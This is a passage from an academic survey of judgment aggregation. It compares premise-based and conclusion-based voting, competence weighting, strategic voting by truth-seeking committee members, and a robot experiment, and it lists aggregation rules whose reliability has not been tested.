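so the group should maximise its accuracy on each premise. But this formula assumes that the rule settles each premise separately. Without that restriction the claim is false, as the committee itself shows. If s is 0.7, the first paper is excellent with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.69. Both are excellent with probability only 0.35, yet the rule appoints Alice. The rule does pick the most probable complete judgment set, so the theorem is sound for a group that wants to be right for the right reasons.

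Terzopoulou and Endriss also ask how an organiser should assign the questions if each premise must have the same number of specialists. With two people, each should judge a different premise. With three, either everyone judges both premises, or one specialist judges each premise and the third person judges both. The second arrangement is better if s exceeds b²(3 − 2b), which is 0.648 when b is 0.6. The third person's votes then have no effect, because a specialist always outweighs one generalist. With four people and b at 0.6, the best assignment is one specialist on each premise and two generalists if s is below 0.69, and two specialists on each premise otherwise.

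For groups of 5 to 15, they computed the best assignment for a range of competences. The assignments in their table always have nearly as many specialists as possible, even for good multitaskers, whose margin over one half shrinks by only a fifth when they judge both premises. For these people, that advice is often wrong. With fifteen people, s = 0.6 and b = 0.58, the table gives six specialists on each premise and three generalists, and the weighted vote is then right about each premise with probability 0.719. If all fifteen judge both premises, a simple majority is right with probability 0.737. The square-root rule of thumb also favours having everyone judge both, because with two premises specialists need a margin about 1.4 times as large as generalists do, and here it is only 1.25 times as large. The advice to specialise is much safer for people whose margin halves when they multitask.

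### Estimating competence

All these weights depend on the members' competence, which groups rarely know. The best evidence of it is a record of past answers to similar questions. If a member was right k times out of m, the natural estimate of their competence is k/m, which gives a weight of ln(k/(m − k)).

Setting weights from members' past records works badly when the records are short. A member who was right on all three past questions gets an infinite weight and overrules everyone with an imperfect record. Among three members whose true competence is 0.6, at least one will have a perfect three-question record more than half the time.

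*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich 2013) examines two alternative weights for a voter with k correct answers out of m. The first is k/m − 1/2, which never exceeds one half. The second depends on a prior distribution over competence. If the prior treats every competence from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the weight is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)), and three correct answers out of three count the same as a known competence of 0.8. This Bayesian weighting is the best possible if the prior is right. Without a prior, no way of using the records is best for every set of competences.

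They compared the methods by simulating groups of five. When they drew the members' competences at random from 0 to 1, the Bayesian weights did best throughout. The natural estimate needed about 60 past answers per member to outperform the cruder weight of k/m − 1/2. The natural estimate needed only about 13 in another simulation, where they chose competences that made the crude weight perform badly. Few courts or committees have 60 comparable past cases in which someone later learned the right answer.

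When the correct answers are unknown, how often members agree can partly replace them as a guide to competence. Two independent members agree when both are right or both are wrong, so members with competences p₁ and p₂ agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). *Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses this formula for how competent one person appears to another. To a judge with competence 0.6, an expert with competence 0.9 appears to have 0.58, and a colleague with 0.6 appears to have 0.52. The judge still ranks the expert higher, but the apparent gap is 0.06 instead of 0.3.

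Shapley and Grofman report a finding by Grofman, Owen and Feld that the log-odds weights can be approximated well from how often each member agrees with the majority. This method is risky in small groups, where each member's own vote helps determine the majority. In the group with competences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the expert agrees with the majority 82 per cent of the time and each of the others 76 per cent. Treating these rates as competences would let the two weaker members together outvote the expert.

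Comparing members in pairs works better. In the same group, the expert agrees with each colleague 58 per cent of the time, and the colleagues agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. If everyone is better than chance, only the competences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 fit these three rates, so the group could recover the right weights without learning any correct answers. But it would need about 2,500 questions just to distinguish 52 per cent agreement from 50. The method also depends on independent errors, because two members who trust the same misleading report will agree often and look like experts.

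Weighting members wrongly can be worse than weighting them equally. Three members who are each right with probability 0.6 reach the correct answer with probability 0.648 by simple majority, but only 0.6 if they mistake one member for an expert and defer to that person. The loss is far greater if the group has real experts but defers to someone else. With two members at 0.9 and one at 0.6, a simple majority is right with probability 0.918, and deferring to the weakest member lowers this to 0.6.

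Small mistakes matter much less, because many different weights lead to the same decisions. In the group with two members at 0.9 and three at 0.6, underrating both experts at 0.7 changes no decisions. Overrating only one of them, at 0.94, lowers the group's reliability from 0.927 to 0.914, which is still above the 0.877 of a simple majority.

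## Voters who share the goal of truth but vote strategically

Weighting votes by competence helps only if members report what their evidence suggests, and nearly every calculation so far has assumed that they do. But in 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed, for votes on a single question, that even members who all want the correct answer can sometimes do better by voting against their own evidence.

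### Why a decisive vote carries information

A vote changes the outcome only when the other votes do not already decide it. A member who wants the outcome to be correct should therefore consider only that situation and ask what is probably true in it.

Suppose a jury of three convicts only if all three agree. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each juror has private evidence that points the right way with probability 0.7. One juror's evidence points to innocence. This juror's vote matters only if the other two vote to convict. If those two follow their own evidence, two pieces of evidence point to guilt and one to innocence, so the defendant is guilty with probability 0.7. The juror should therefore vote to convict, although a juror deciding alone on the same evidence should acquit.

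Connected questions can create this incentive even under simple majority voting. Suppose three members with competence 0.65 use the premise-based procedure to decide R, the claim that P and Q are both true. Each premise has an even chance of being true, and the members care only about the verdict on R. One member has evidence for P and against Q, and the other two vote according to their evidence. If this member votes no on Q, Q passes only if both of the others accept it. A yes vote on P then makes a difference only if the others are split on P. In that case, two of the three pieces of evidence favour each premise, as in the three-judge table, and R is true with probability only 0.65² = 0.42, so the member should vote no on P as well.

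If everyone with mixed evidence votes this way, every ballot is either yes to both premises or no to both, and the procedure gives the same verdicts as a vote on the conclusion. At this competence the pattern is an equilibrium: no member can improve the group's chances by changing their vote alone. It raises the probability of a correct verdict on R from 0.758 to 0.770. But the probability of being right for the right reasons falls from 0.516 to 0.336, because the group can no longer accept one premise and reject the other.

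The incentive to vote strategically weakens as the group grows. With 101 members, a majority for Q is strong evidence that Q is true, even to someone whose own evidence is against it. If each member's competence is 0.6, R is true with probability 0.58 when the mixed member's vote on P is decisive, so that member should vote yes on P.

### Rules that make truthful voting optimal

Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, ask which voting rules remove the incentive to vote strategically, rather than taking the rule as given. *Bargaining and Judgment Aggregation* (Bozbay 2012) gives the full model. There are two independent premises, and each member receives evidence for or against each one. The evidence is more likely to be right than wrong, and is independent across members given the facts. The priors can take any values, and evidence can be more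 reliable when a premise is true than when it is false.

In this model, voting truthfully means reporting one's evidence. A rule uses the information efficiently if, for every possible combination of evidence, truthful votes lead to the decision that someone who saw all the evidence would choose. A theorem that Andrew McLennan published in 1998 implies that truthful voting is an equilibrium under such a rule. Because all members want the same thing, a member could gain by deviating only by improving the group's decision, which is already the best available.

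For any goal the members share, there is a rule that treats them all equally and achieves this. Whether a simple rule can do it depends on the goal. Bozbay and colleagues focus on quota rules, which accept each premise if the number of yes votes reaches a fixed threshold for that premise.

If members want the whole judgment set to be correct, exactly one rule works, and it is a quota rule. When evidence is equally reliable for true and false premises, the threshold for a premise with prior π is the smallest k for which

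π/(1 − π) × (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n) > 1.

With even priors this is a simple majority, so the premise-based procedure is the right rule, as Hartmann and Sprenger found for truthful voters. The new result is that truth-seeking members then have no reason to vote untruthfully.

The two analyses disagree for other priors. If P has a prior of 0.9 and there are eleven members with competence 0.6, the threshold is three votes. Hartmann and Sprenger would exclude this rule as biased. But under a simple majority, a member with evidence against P would be decisive only when the other ten were evenly split. P would then be true with probability 0.86, so the member should vote for P and withhold the contrary evidence. The lower threshold already accounts for the prior, so members can report their evidence even when they don't believe the conclusion it supports.

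The same thresholds work when members care only about a conclusion that depends on whether exactly one of two premises is true. For example, a government may rescue a bank only if the bank has short-term or long-term liquidity problems, but not both. When one premise is probably true and the other is probably false, it is more likely than not that exactly one is true. The most likely answers on the premises therefore always give the most likely conclusion.

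### Conjunctions and the limits of quota rules

When a conclusion R requires both premises, P and Q, quota rules sometimes fail. Bozbay's exact test first finds the smallest number of members with evidence for P that would make R more likely true than false if everyone had evidence for Q. It then finds the same minimum for Q, assuming everyone has evidence for P. A quota rule works if and only if R is still more likely true than false when the evidence for both premises is at its minimum. For three members and even priors, the test gives the following results.

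| Competence | When R is more likely true than false | Quota rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.573 to 0.618 | All six pieces of evidence are favourable | All three votes on each premise |
| 0.618 to 0.707 | At least five of the six are favourable | None |
| Above 0.707 | At least two of three are favourable on each premise | Two votes on each premise |

When competence is below 0.573, R is improbable whatever the evidence, and the model excludes such cases. In the middle range, the group should accept R when one premise has three votes and the other has two. A quota rule can do this only if both thresholds are two or lower, but such a rule also wrongly accepts R when each premise has just two votes. In Bozbay's example of failure, competence is 0.7, and raising both priors from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to make simple majorities work again.

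The solution is to add an exception to a quota rule. One version accepts both premises whenever the votes make R probable, and otherwise rejects both. With three members of competence 0.65, this rule is right about R with probability 0.776, compared with 0.770 for the all-or-nothing equilibrium and 0.758 for truthful premise-based voting. It gives the same verdicts as the Bayesian outsider whom Hartmann and colleagues used as a benchmark, and it also gives members a reason to answer that outsider honestly.

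De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, object that whoever designs the rule has to know the priors and the members' competence. They also describe the existence of a suitable quota rule as a knife-edge result, since only one pair of thresholds can work. That seems too harsh, because in the table the same thresholds work for every competence above 0.707. But the objection does apply to a small group with low competence, where a modest error about competence can lead the designer to choose the wrong rule.

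### Premises that restrict one another

Bozbay (2015), in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, considers two premises that cannot both be false. In one example, the European Commission must judge whether a candidate country has met its political criteria and whether the country's economy is unstable, knowing that if the country has not met the criteria, its economy is unstable.

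Members must submit consistent ballots, but a member's evidence can still point against both premises, perhaps because it comes from different experts. Such a member can't report all of this evidence, and Bozbay counts a vote for either "P only" or "Q only" as truthful.

This small change makes efficiency impossible for members who want the whole judgment set to be correct. Suppose that everyone's evidence is against both premises. They might all vote "P only" or all vote "Q only", and an efficient rule has to reach the same decision either way. But members would also all vote "P only" if their evidence all favoured P alone, and "Q only" if it all favoured Q alone, and then the two sets of ballots call for different decisions. The ballots are the same whichever evidence produced them, so no rule can meet both requirements. Allowing members to abstain would solve the problem, because a member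 with conflicting evidence could then cast a distinct ballot.

If members care only about whether both premises are true, an efficient rule exists when it is right to accept the conclusion R only if every member has evidence for both premises. This condition is narrow. With three members of competence 0.6, and the other two possibilities equally likely, it holds only if the prior probability that both premises are true is between about 0.23 and 0.325. When it holds, the group can vote directly on R and require unanimity. A quota rule would not work, because it would have to require unanimity on each premise separately, and a group divided on both premises would then reject both, even though at least one must be true.

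### The two procedures in equilibrium

De Clippel and Eliaz take the voting rule as fixed and ask how well truth-seeking members can do with each procedure. Their model allows any number of premises, any logical rule connecting them to the conclusion, and any priors. A member's evidence on different premises can be related, but different members' evidence is independent given the facts. Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals need not be equally bad. Members vote on each premise or, in what De Clippel and Eliaz call outcome-based voting, on the conclusion. A premise or conclusion passes if it receives a given share of the votes, which can be set anywhere above one half and below unanimity.

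They prove that for every equilibrium of outcome-based voting in which all members follow the same strategy, premise-based voting has an equilibrium with the same results. In the contract case, members vote yes on both premises if they would have voted yes on R, and no on both if they would have voted no. Since the others submit only these two kinds of ballot, nobody can gain by submitting a different kind.

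The best equilibrium under premise-based voting is therefore at least as good as the best under outcome-based voting, in groups of any size. This is consistent with Bovens and Rabinowicz's finding that small and less competent groups can do better by voting on the conclusion, because they assumed truthful votes. In the group with competence 0.65, strategic members can turn the premise-based procedure into a vote on the conclusion whenever that is an improvement. The theorem doesn't cover being right for the right reasons, which this strategy makes much less likely. Bad equilibria also carry over along with good ones. If everyone in a group of three always votes no, for example, no single member can change the result under either procedure.

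Premise-based voting can also be strictly better. In de Clippel and Eliaz's example, three members must decide whether at least two of three premises are true. The true premises are 1 and 3 with probability 0.4. In that case, each member sees the whole truth with probability 1/2, only premise 1 with probability 1/4, and only premise 3 with probability 1/4. Premise 1 is the only true premise with probability 0.15, and so is premise 3. Members' evidence is correct in these and all other cases.

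A member who sees only premise 1 can't tell whether premise 3 is also true. If members vote truthfully on the premises, someone who missed premise 3 can still help establish premise 1, and the group errs with probability 0.125. If they vote on the outcome, the group does best when a member who sees a single true premise votes yes one time in five, and it then errs with probability 0.172.

### Why large groups can vote on the conclusion after all

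The advantage of premise-based voting nearly disappears in large groups. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that for almost all ways in which evidence can depend on the facts, outcome-based voting has equilibria whose probability of error approaches zero as the group grows. When voters are truthful, by contrast, a large group whose members have competence between 0.5 and 0.707 almost never recognises a true conjunction by voting on it.

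The tenure case shows how strategic voting avoids this threshold. Suppose members have competence 0.6. Those with evidence for both premises vote yes on R, those with evidence for neither vote no, and those with evidence for just one vote yes 36 per cent of the time. The expected share of yes votes is then 53 per cent if both premises are true, 43 per cent if only one is, and 33 per cent if neither is. A simple majority therefore separates worthy candidates from unworthy ones more reliably as the group grows.

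Convergence requires a large group, however. With 101 members, this voting pattern gives the right answer about R with probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for truthful votes on the conclusion and 0.98 for truthful votes on the premises. With 1,001 members, its probability of being right exceeds 0.99. Members also have to know roughly how competent everyone is and vote against their evidence at the right rate. Voting truthfully on the premises requires neither, which seems a good practical reason to prefer it even where the theorem shows that the procedures are almost equal.

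De Clippel and Eliaz also construct an exception in which outcome-based voting fails however large the group is. The conclusion again requires two of three premises. When only premise 2 is true, members receive the same two misleading signals as in two situations where the conclusion is true, in proportions between those of the two situations. Whatever strategy members use, the expected share of yes votes must then also lie between the shares in those two situations, so it can't be below the threshold when both of them are above it. Votes on the separate premises can still distinguish the three situations.

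Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, returns to truthful voting. When votes are truthful, the premise-based procedure accepts a conjunction more readily than the conclusion-based procedure does, and it accepts a conclusion that needs only one true premise less readily. Miyashita proves that, with majority voting in a group of at least three, these are the only kinds of conclusion that one procedure always accepts more readily than the other.

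Suppose again that R requires two of three premises. If one member accepts premises 1 and 2, another accepts 2 and 3, and the third accepts none, R passes under conclusion-based voting because two members accept it, but fails under premise-based voting because only premise 2 has a majority. If one member instead accepts only premise 1, another only premise 2, and the third both, R passes under premise-based voting although only one member accepts it. The argument that conclusion-based voting is more cautious therefore holds for conjunctions but not for more complicated legal tests.

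For large groups, Miyashita confirms List's finding that truthful voting on the conclusion is reliable only under an extra condition. De Clippel and Eliaz show that this condition is almost never needed when members vote strategically.

### Members who want their own view to prevail

The members considered so far would be glad to be overruled on others' evidence when they were wrong. But many real committee members are convinced they are right and want the group to agree with them. Dietrich and List studied such members in work published in 2007, and List applies their results to the tenure committee.

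Suppose the members have the judgments in the three-judge table and care most about the final decision. Under the premise-based procedure, truthful votes give the candidate tenure. The member who admires only the candidate's teaching can prevent this by voting no on teaching too, and the member who admires only the research can prevent it by voting no on research too. Under the conclusion-based procedure, no member can gain by lying.

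Dietrich and List call such members outcome-oriented. Under the premise-based procedure, they do best by voting yes on every premise if they accept the conclusion and no on every premise otherwise. If everyone does this, the two procedures always reach the same verdict. Reason-oriented members, who care most about the group's answers on the premises, vote truthfully, so the procedures can still reach different verdicts.

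These members cast the same all-or-nothing ballots as truth-seeking members of a small group, but they also cast them in large groups, where the ballots remove the premise-based procedure's large advantage. That advantage therefore depends on what members want as well as on their competence. List suggests that public deliberation might encourage an interest in reasons, or make members afraid of being caught misrepresenting their views, but describes the effect on motives as speculation.

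A rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever answer falsely and thereby change the group's answer on a proposition to match their own. Dietrich and List proved that, for three or more members and an agenda like the tenure example, no strategy-proof rule can accept every consistent profile, treat members equally, respect unanimous judgments, and always return a complete and consistent judgment set. Voting only on the conclusion is strategy-proof, and requiring large majorities can be too, but both leave the group without an answer on some propositions.

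### Manipulating numerical estimates

Dietrich and List (2026) extend this analysis to quantities. A member can manipulate the group's figure for a variable if the figure differs from the member's own estimate and some false report would move it toward that estimate.

The mean is easy to manipulate. In the earlier forecasting example, the mean estimate of productivity was 103,000 euros per worker. Expert 1, who estimated 116,000, could raise the mean to exactly that figure by reporting 155,000. The same exaggeration would not change the median, which would stay at 106,000.

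Dietrich and List prove that any rule accepting every consistent profile must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity to be immune to manipulation. Without independence, the group's figure for one variable can depend on estimates of another, so a member can sometimes shift it by lying about the other variable. If monotonicity fails, the group's figure can change when a member adopts it, and a member can sometimes exploit this by lying about that variable. These two conditions do not quite guarantee immunity, but the issue-by-issue median is fully immune.

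Unlike the median itself, the premise-based version is not immune to strategic voting. The panel might choose this version to keep its forecasts consistent. With productivity and employment as premises, the panel forecasts a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, which expert 2 thinks is too low. By reporting productivity as 120,000 instead of 87,000, expert 2 raises the median for productivity to 116,000 and the panel's GDP forecast to 3,016 billion.

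Any other rule that avoids this conflict lacks some other desirable property. For the agendas covered by their earlier impossibility theorem, Dietrich and List show that no rule is at once immune to manipulation, consistent for every profile, anonymous, and neutral between two competing sets of estimates. They note that members who can manipulate the outcome may still have no reason to, because they may not know how others will vote or may value honesty for its own sake.

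Strategy-proofness in this sense does not prevent strategic voting by people who only want the truth. A rule that requires a unanimous vote to convict is strategy-proof, because a juror who believes the defendant is innocent can secure an acquittal by voting that way. Yet a truth-seeking juror with evidence of innocence can have good reason to vote for conviction. A designer can look for a strategy-proof rule if members want their own judgments to prevail, but if members defer to one another's evidence, the designer has to fit the voting thresholds to the prior probabilities and the quality of that evidence.

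## What has been tested, and why so little

Nearly all reliability figures for connected yes-or-no questions come from formulas or simulations, in which the modeller sets the voters' competence. Only one published experiment appears to have compared different aggregation rules on such questions in the physical world and checked the results against the truth. In that experiment, reported in *Selecting judgment aggregation rules for NAO robots* (Ganesan, Slavkovik and colleagues, 2012), five small humanoid robots judged whether a sound was coming from inside a box.

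### Five robots and a box

Each robot answered five questions:

- p: Can it hear a sound?
- q: Can it see a box, at some distance L?
- r: Can it hear the sound a second time, from distance L/2?
- s: Has the energy of the sound risen in proportion to the distance covered?
- x: Is the sound coming from inside the box?

The question about energy relies on sound pressure being inversely proportional to distance from the source. A robot that walks halfway to the box should measure about twice the pressure if the source is in the box. If the source is as far behind the box as the robot's starting point is in front of it, the pressure should rise by only a third.

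The conclusion x holds exactly when p, q, r and s all hold. Ganesan and colleagues also stipulated that q implies r and that r implies s. The robots sent their answers to a program that applied either the premise-based or the conclusion-based procedure. The team collected 50 profiles.

| True source of the sound | Profiles | Premise-based answer | Conclusion-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 25 | Inside | Outside |
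| Inside the box | 5 | Inside | Inside |
| Outside the box | 10 | Outside | Outside |
| Outside, but close to the box and in line with it | 5 | Inside | Inside |
| Outside, but close to the box and in line with it | 5 | Inside | Outside |

The premise-based procedure was right in 40 profiles and the conclusion-based procedure in 20. They disagreed in 30, and the premise-based procedure was right in 25 of those.

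Ganesan and colleagues later applied a distance-based rule to the stored profiles. They report that it did worse than the premise-based procedure, but give no figures. Pigozzi and Hartmann's simulations had favoured merging at low competence. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because nobody had measured the robots' competence.

### How much the robots' results prove

Ganesan and colleagues say that the experiment "fails by design" in the ten profiles where the source was outside the box but in line with it. In these profiles, all four premises can be true even though the sound comes from outside, so even perfect robots could deduce the wrong answer. The contrast between the two procedures is sharper without these profiles. The premise-based procedure was right in all 40 of the others, and the conclusion-based procedure was right in 15.

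The totals also depend on how often the sound came from inside the box, as it did in 30 of the 50 profiles. The conclusion-based procedure answered "outside" 40 times, and always answering "outside" would also have scored 20. With each procedure's success rates for inside and outside sources unchanged, the conclusion-based procedure would have scored higher if the sound had come from inside in fewer than about 23 per cent of profiles.

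The number of disagreements is surprisingly high. Because q implies r and r implies s, x is true exactly when p and q are, so the agenda is the contract case with two redundant premises. If both premises are true and five members judge them with equal competence and independent errors, the probability that the premise-based procedure is right and the conclusion-based procedure wrong is at most 0.23, whatever their competence. Even with four separate premises, it would be at most 0.47. The robots produced this result in 25 of the 30 profiles with the sound inside, so their errors almost certainly didn't follow the standard model. Perhaps some robots could hear the sound but not see the box, and others the reverse, which would be an ideal case for voting on the premises.

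Every count in the table is a multiple of five, which suggests the team recorded the same scenes repeatedly. If the 30 disagreements were independent, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would arise by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. If they were six scenes recorded five times each, the split would be 5 to 1, and one at least that uneven would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time.

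Ganesan and colleagues think the premise-based procedure did well because the robots read the premises from their sensors but had to infer x. They expect the procedure to lose its advantage if a sensor could detect x directly. Their explanation fits the case of the climate scientists, but they tried only one set of questions, so they could not test it on another.

The result for the distance-based rule adds little. If the rule was the Hamming median rule and the robots' answers obeyed the stipulated links, most of the comparison can be worked out by simple counting. With five members, whenever the premise-based procedure accepts x and the conclusion-based procedure rejects it, the Hamming median rule either rejects x or returns a tie. It could therefore return a tie at best in the 25 profiles that gave the premise-based procedure its lead.

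In the 2016 lecture notes, Slavkovik summarised the experiment more broadly, as showing that the premise-based procedure beats both the conclusion-based procedure and the median rule when the premises are "propositional variables" (simple statements that don't contain other statements). But the experiment had no complex premises for comparison. The broader claim is also false in general, because small groups of low competence can do better by voting on the conclusion.

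### Other experiments and simulations

Crowdsourcing provides much more data, but mostly on separate questions. Endriss describes a version of log-odds weighting that estimates each worker's competence from agreement with the majority, as

(number of agreements + 0.5) / (number of answers + 1).

The added constants prevent infinite weights. A worker who agrees with the majority three times out of three gets an estimated competence of 0.875 and a weight of 1.95. Endriss reports that this rule worked well in a 2014 experiment in which non-experts labelled linguistic data. The method treats the items as independent, so its success is evidence about how to weight people but not about how to reconcile premises with a conclusion.

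Gieske, van der Pol and Endriss, in *Empirical Evaluation of Collective Rationality for Quota Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, came close to measuring accuracy on connected questions. They drew a "correct" judgment set at random and gave each simulated member a copy with random errors, starting again whenever a copy was inconsistent. They then applied quota rules with thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent of the votes and counted how often the result was consistent, but did not check whether it matched the "correct" set.

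In one of their simulations, ten members judged four propositions, at least one of which had to be true. Theory guarantees a consistent result only for thresholds up to 30 per cent, but the results were almost always consistent up to 50 per cent. A consistent result can still be worthless, however. If members choose at random among the 15 consistent judgment sets, each member accepts any given proposition with probability 8/15, or about 0.53. A large group with a threshold of 50 per cent will then accept all four propositions, which is always consistent but correct in only one case out of fifteen.

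*Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2017) reports randomised experiments on ways of combining people's views about conflicting arguments, such as those over a suspect's guilt. Participants generally preferred rules that adopt the most common view to rules that never contradict any member. The experiments didn't compare the results with known answers, so the findings are only about what people will accept.

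### Whether truth-tracking is still under-explored

Endriss wrote in 2015 that there was "precious little research" on truth-tracking. Slavkovik wrote in 2016 that it was under-explored, apart from some work on the premise-based procedure, the conclusion-based procedure and the median rule. Terzopoulou (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation June Project*, said that the existing work covered only two independent propositions or "easy" rules. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019), which extends the standard methods to statements of probability, left the subject to future research.

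The description needs one qualification, because a very general result already existed. Pivato proved in 2011 that a rule picks the most probable answer under some prior and some model of independent errors if and only if it is a scoring rule. Under such a rule, each member's vote gives points to every possible answer, and the answer with the most points wins. Dietrich (2011), in *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, worked out the points for n equally competent members. A member who submits judgment set A gives set T

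ln P(A is submitted, given that T is true) + (1/n) × ln P(T is true)

points. Adding up the points is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the winner is the most probable judgment set. Anyone who can specify the priors and how members err can therefore write down the best rule for getting the whole set right. The theorem doesn't reveal how often a familiar rule is right when people err in realistic ways.

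Research since 2016 has mostly examined the same few rules in more depth. Alabert and Farré added the path-by-path rule, and with Montes they later found the optimal rules for two premises. Terzopoulou and Endriss allowed for missing answers, again with two premises. Dietrich and List's 2026 theorems apply to any set of connected variables, but they cover only the issue-by-issue median, which can produce inconsistent judgments.

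Another difficulty is that the better aggregator can depend on how the members deliberated beforehand (Siebe 2024, *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation*). In both of Siebe's models, deliberation makes individuals more competent but the group less competent. The same happens if discussion raises the competence of three independent voters from 0.6 to 0.63 but also makes them all vote alike, because their majority is then right with probability 0.63 instead of 0.648.

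A good deal is now known about the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, so Slavkovik's statement is out of date for them, but it still holds for most other rules.

### Likely causes of the neglect

The field's traditions are probably the main reason so little has been tested. Dietrich wrote in 2011 that impossibility findings had dominated the theory until recently. The newer rules had not yet been proposed, so researchers could not test their accuracy. When new rules appeared, researchers judged them by existing standards. Slavkovik's *Judgment Aggregation for Multiagent Systems* (2012) has a long chapter on selecting a rule, with sections on anonymity, majorities, unanimity, monotonicity and separability. Lang and colleagues compare the newer rules by similar properties. Work on fairness has also continued, for example in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021). The simulation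 by Gieske and colleagues is the clearest sign of these priorities, because their program had already generated the correct answers.

Terzopoulou says that little has been tested because the logical links between propositions are complicated, and this is a real obstacle. A complete error model gives the probability of every judgment set a member might submit, for every set that might be true. With k consistent sets, this takes k(k − 1) separate numbers. The contract case needs 12, and a conclusion with ten independent premises needs more than a million. The standard model needs only one number, the members' competence, because it assumes that errors on different premises are unrelated.

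That assumption fails when the premises restrict one another, and the modeller then has to decide what members do when their impressions clash. The simulated members in Gieske and colleagues' study start again, but a real person might keep the impressions they trust most and drop the others. Where the premises are independent, Hartmann and Sprenger have already proved which unbiased rule is best for getting the whole judgment set right, so there is less reason to test other rules in the cases that are easiest to model.

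Computational difficulty is a weaker explanation for the lack of testing. Endriss notes that quota rules are easy to compute, while no known method computes the Hamming median rule quickly on every large agenda. Slavkovik calls the computational difficulty of aggregating judgments a strong shortcoming of the field. This matters when merging large databases, but the contract agenda has only four consistent judgment sets. Even twenty independent premises give only about a million, which a computer can check one by one.

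The shortage of data explains why there are so few experiments. A researcher needs connected questions, several people or machines that can judge them, and a way to find out the right answers. Courts have the questions and the judges, but seldom a way to find out the right answers. Slavkovik observes that, outside the courts, people tend to avoid such complex collective decisions and prefer to talk until they agree. Ganesan and colleagues had difficulty even with robots, because they needed questions that a robot could judge in more than one way. The shortage doesn't explain why there are also so few simulations, since those don't need such data.

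### Rules with no published reliability result

No study published between 2017 and 2026 appears to report how often the following rules reach the correct answer on connected yes-or-no questions. Lang and colleagues describe the first four, Dietrich proposed the next two, and Endriss lists the last.

| Rule | How it chooses a judgment set |
|---|---|
| Maximal Condorcet | Keep majority answers until no more will fit, and return every set that can result |
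| Ranked agenda (the counterpart of ranked pairs in elections) | Go through the answers from most to least supported, keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept |
| Leximax | Agree with as many of the largest majorities as possible, then as many of the next largest, and so on |
| Young | Remove as few members as possible until the majorities among the rest are consistent |
| Reversal scoring (the counterpart of the Borda count) | Give each member's answer one point for every answer the member would have to change in order to abandon it, and choose the set with the most points |
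| Score approximation | Choose the set whose own pattern of points is closest to the members' average pattern |
| Average voter | Return the judgment set of the member who is closest to the group as a whole |

For the contract case, the existing figures for the Hamming median rule also cover the ranked agenda, leximax and Young rules. When an odd number of judges produces inconsistent majorities, the majorities accept P, accept Q and reject R, and any two of these answers are consistent. All four rules then drop the answer with the smallest majority, so they can differ only when two or more majorities tie for smallest. If such a tie counts as a rejection of R whenever one of the tied sets rejects R, the same figures apply to all four rules.

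The maximal Condorcet rule is less useful because it returns a three-way tie whenever the majorities in the contract case are inconsistent, whatever their sizes. Dietrich notes that it is not a scoring rule, so by Pivato's theorem no model of independent errors makes its results the most probable.

Reversal scoring, which takes more work, gives each of a judge's answers a score equal to the number of answers the judge would have to change to reverse it. A judge who accepts P, Q and R would have to change two answers to reject P, because rejecting P means rejecting R too, so the judge's yes to P earns two points. A judge who rejects everything would have to change all three answers to accept R, so that judge's no to R earns three. On the three-judge table, "P only" and "Q only" tie with nine points each, and the other two sets get eight.

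With three judges, reversal scoring always gives the same verdict on R as the conclusion-based procedure. At competence 0.6, with even priors and ties broken at random, it gets the whole judgment set right with probability 0.401, compared with 0.420 for the premise-based procedure. When both premises are true, a large group using reversal scoring will recognise this only if competence is above about 0.643, slightly more than the Hamming median rule requires.

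The rules differ more on larger agendas. In an example from Lang and colleagues, 17 members judge five propositions: "p and r", "p and s", q, "p and q", and t. Six members accept all five, four accept all except q and "p and q", and seven accept only q. Majorities accept q by 13 to 4, reject "p and q" by 11 to 6, and accept each of the other three by 10 to 7. The ranked agenda rule keeps the two largest majorities, which together imply that p is false, so it rejects "p and r" and "p and s". The Hamming median rule instead overrides the majority against "p and q" and accepts all five propositions.

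Suppose that the members judged p, q, r, s and t separately, with competence 0.6, independent errors and even priors. Ten of the 17 must then have accepted p. The set chosen by the Hamming median rule is correct with probability 0.56, and the set chosen by the ranked agenda rule with probability 0.17. One profile isn't enough to show which rule is more reliable overall. Repeating the calculation over many simulated profiles would show this for this agenda, but nobody seems to have published such a simulation.
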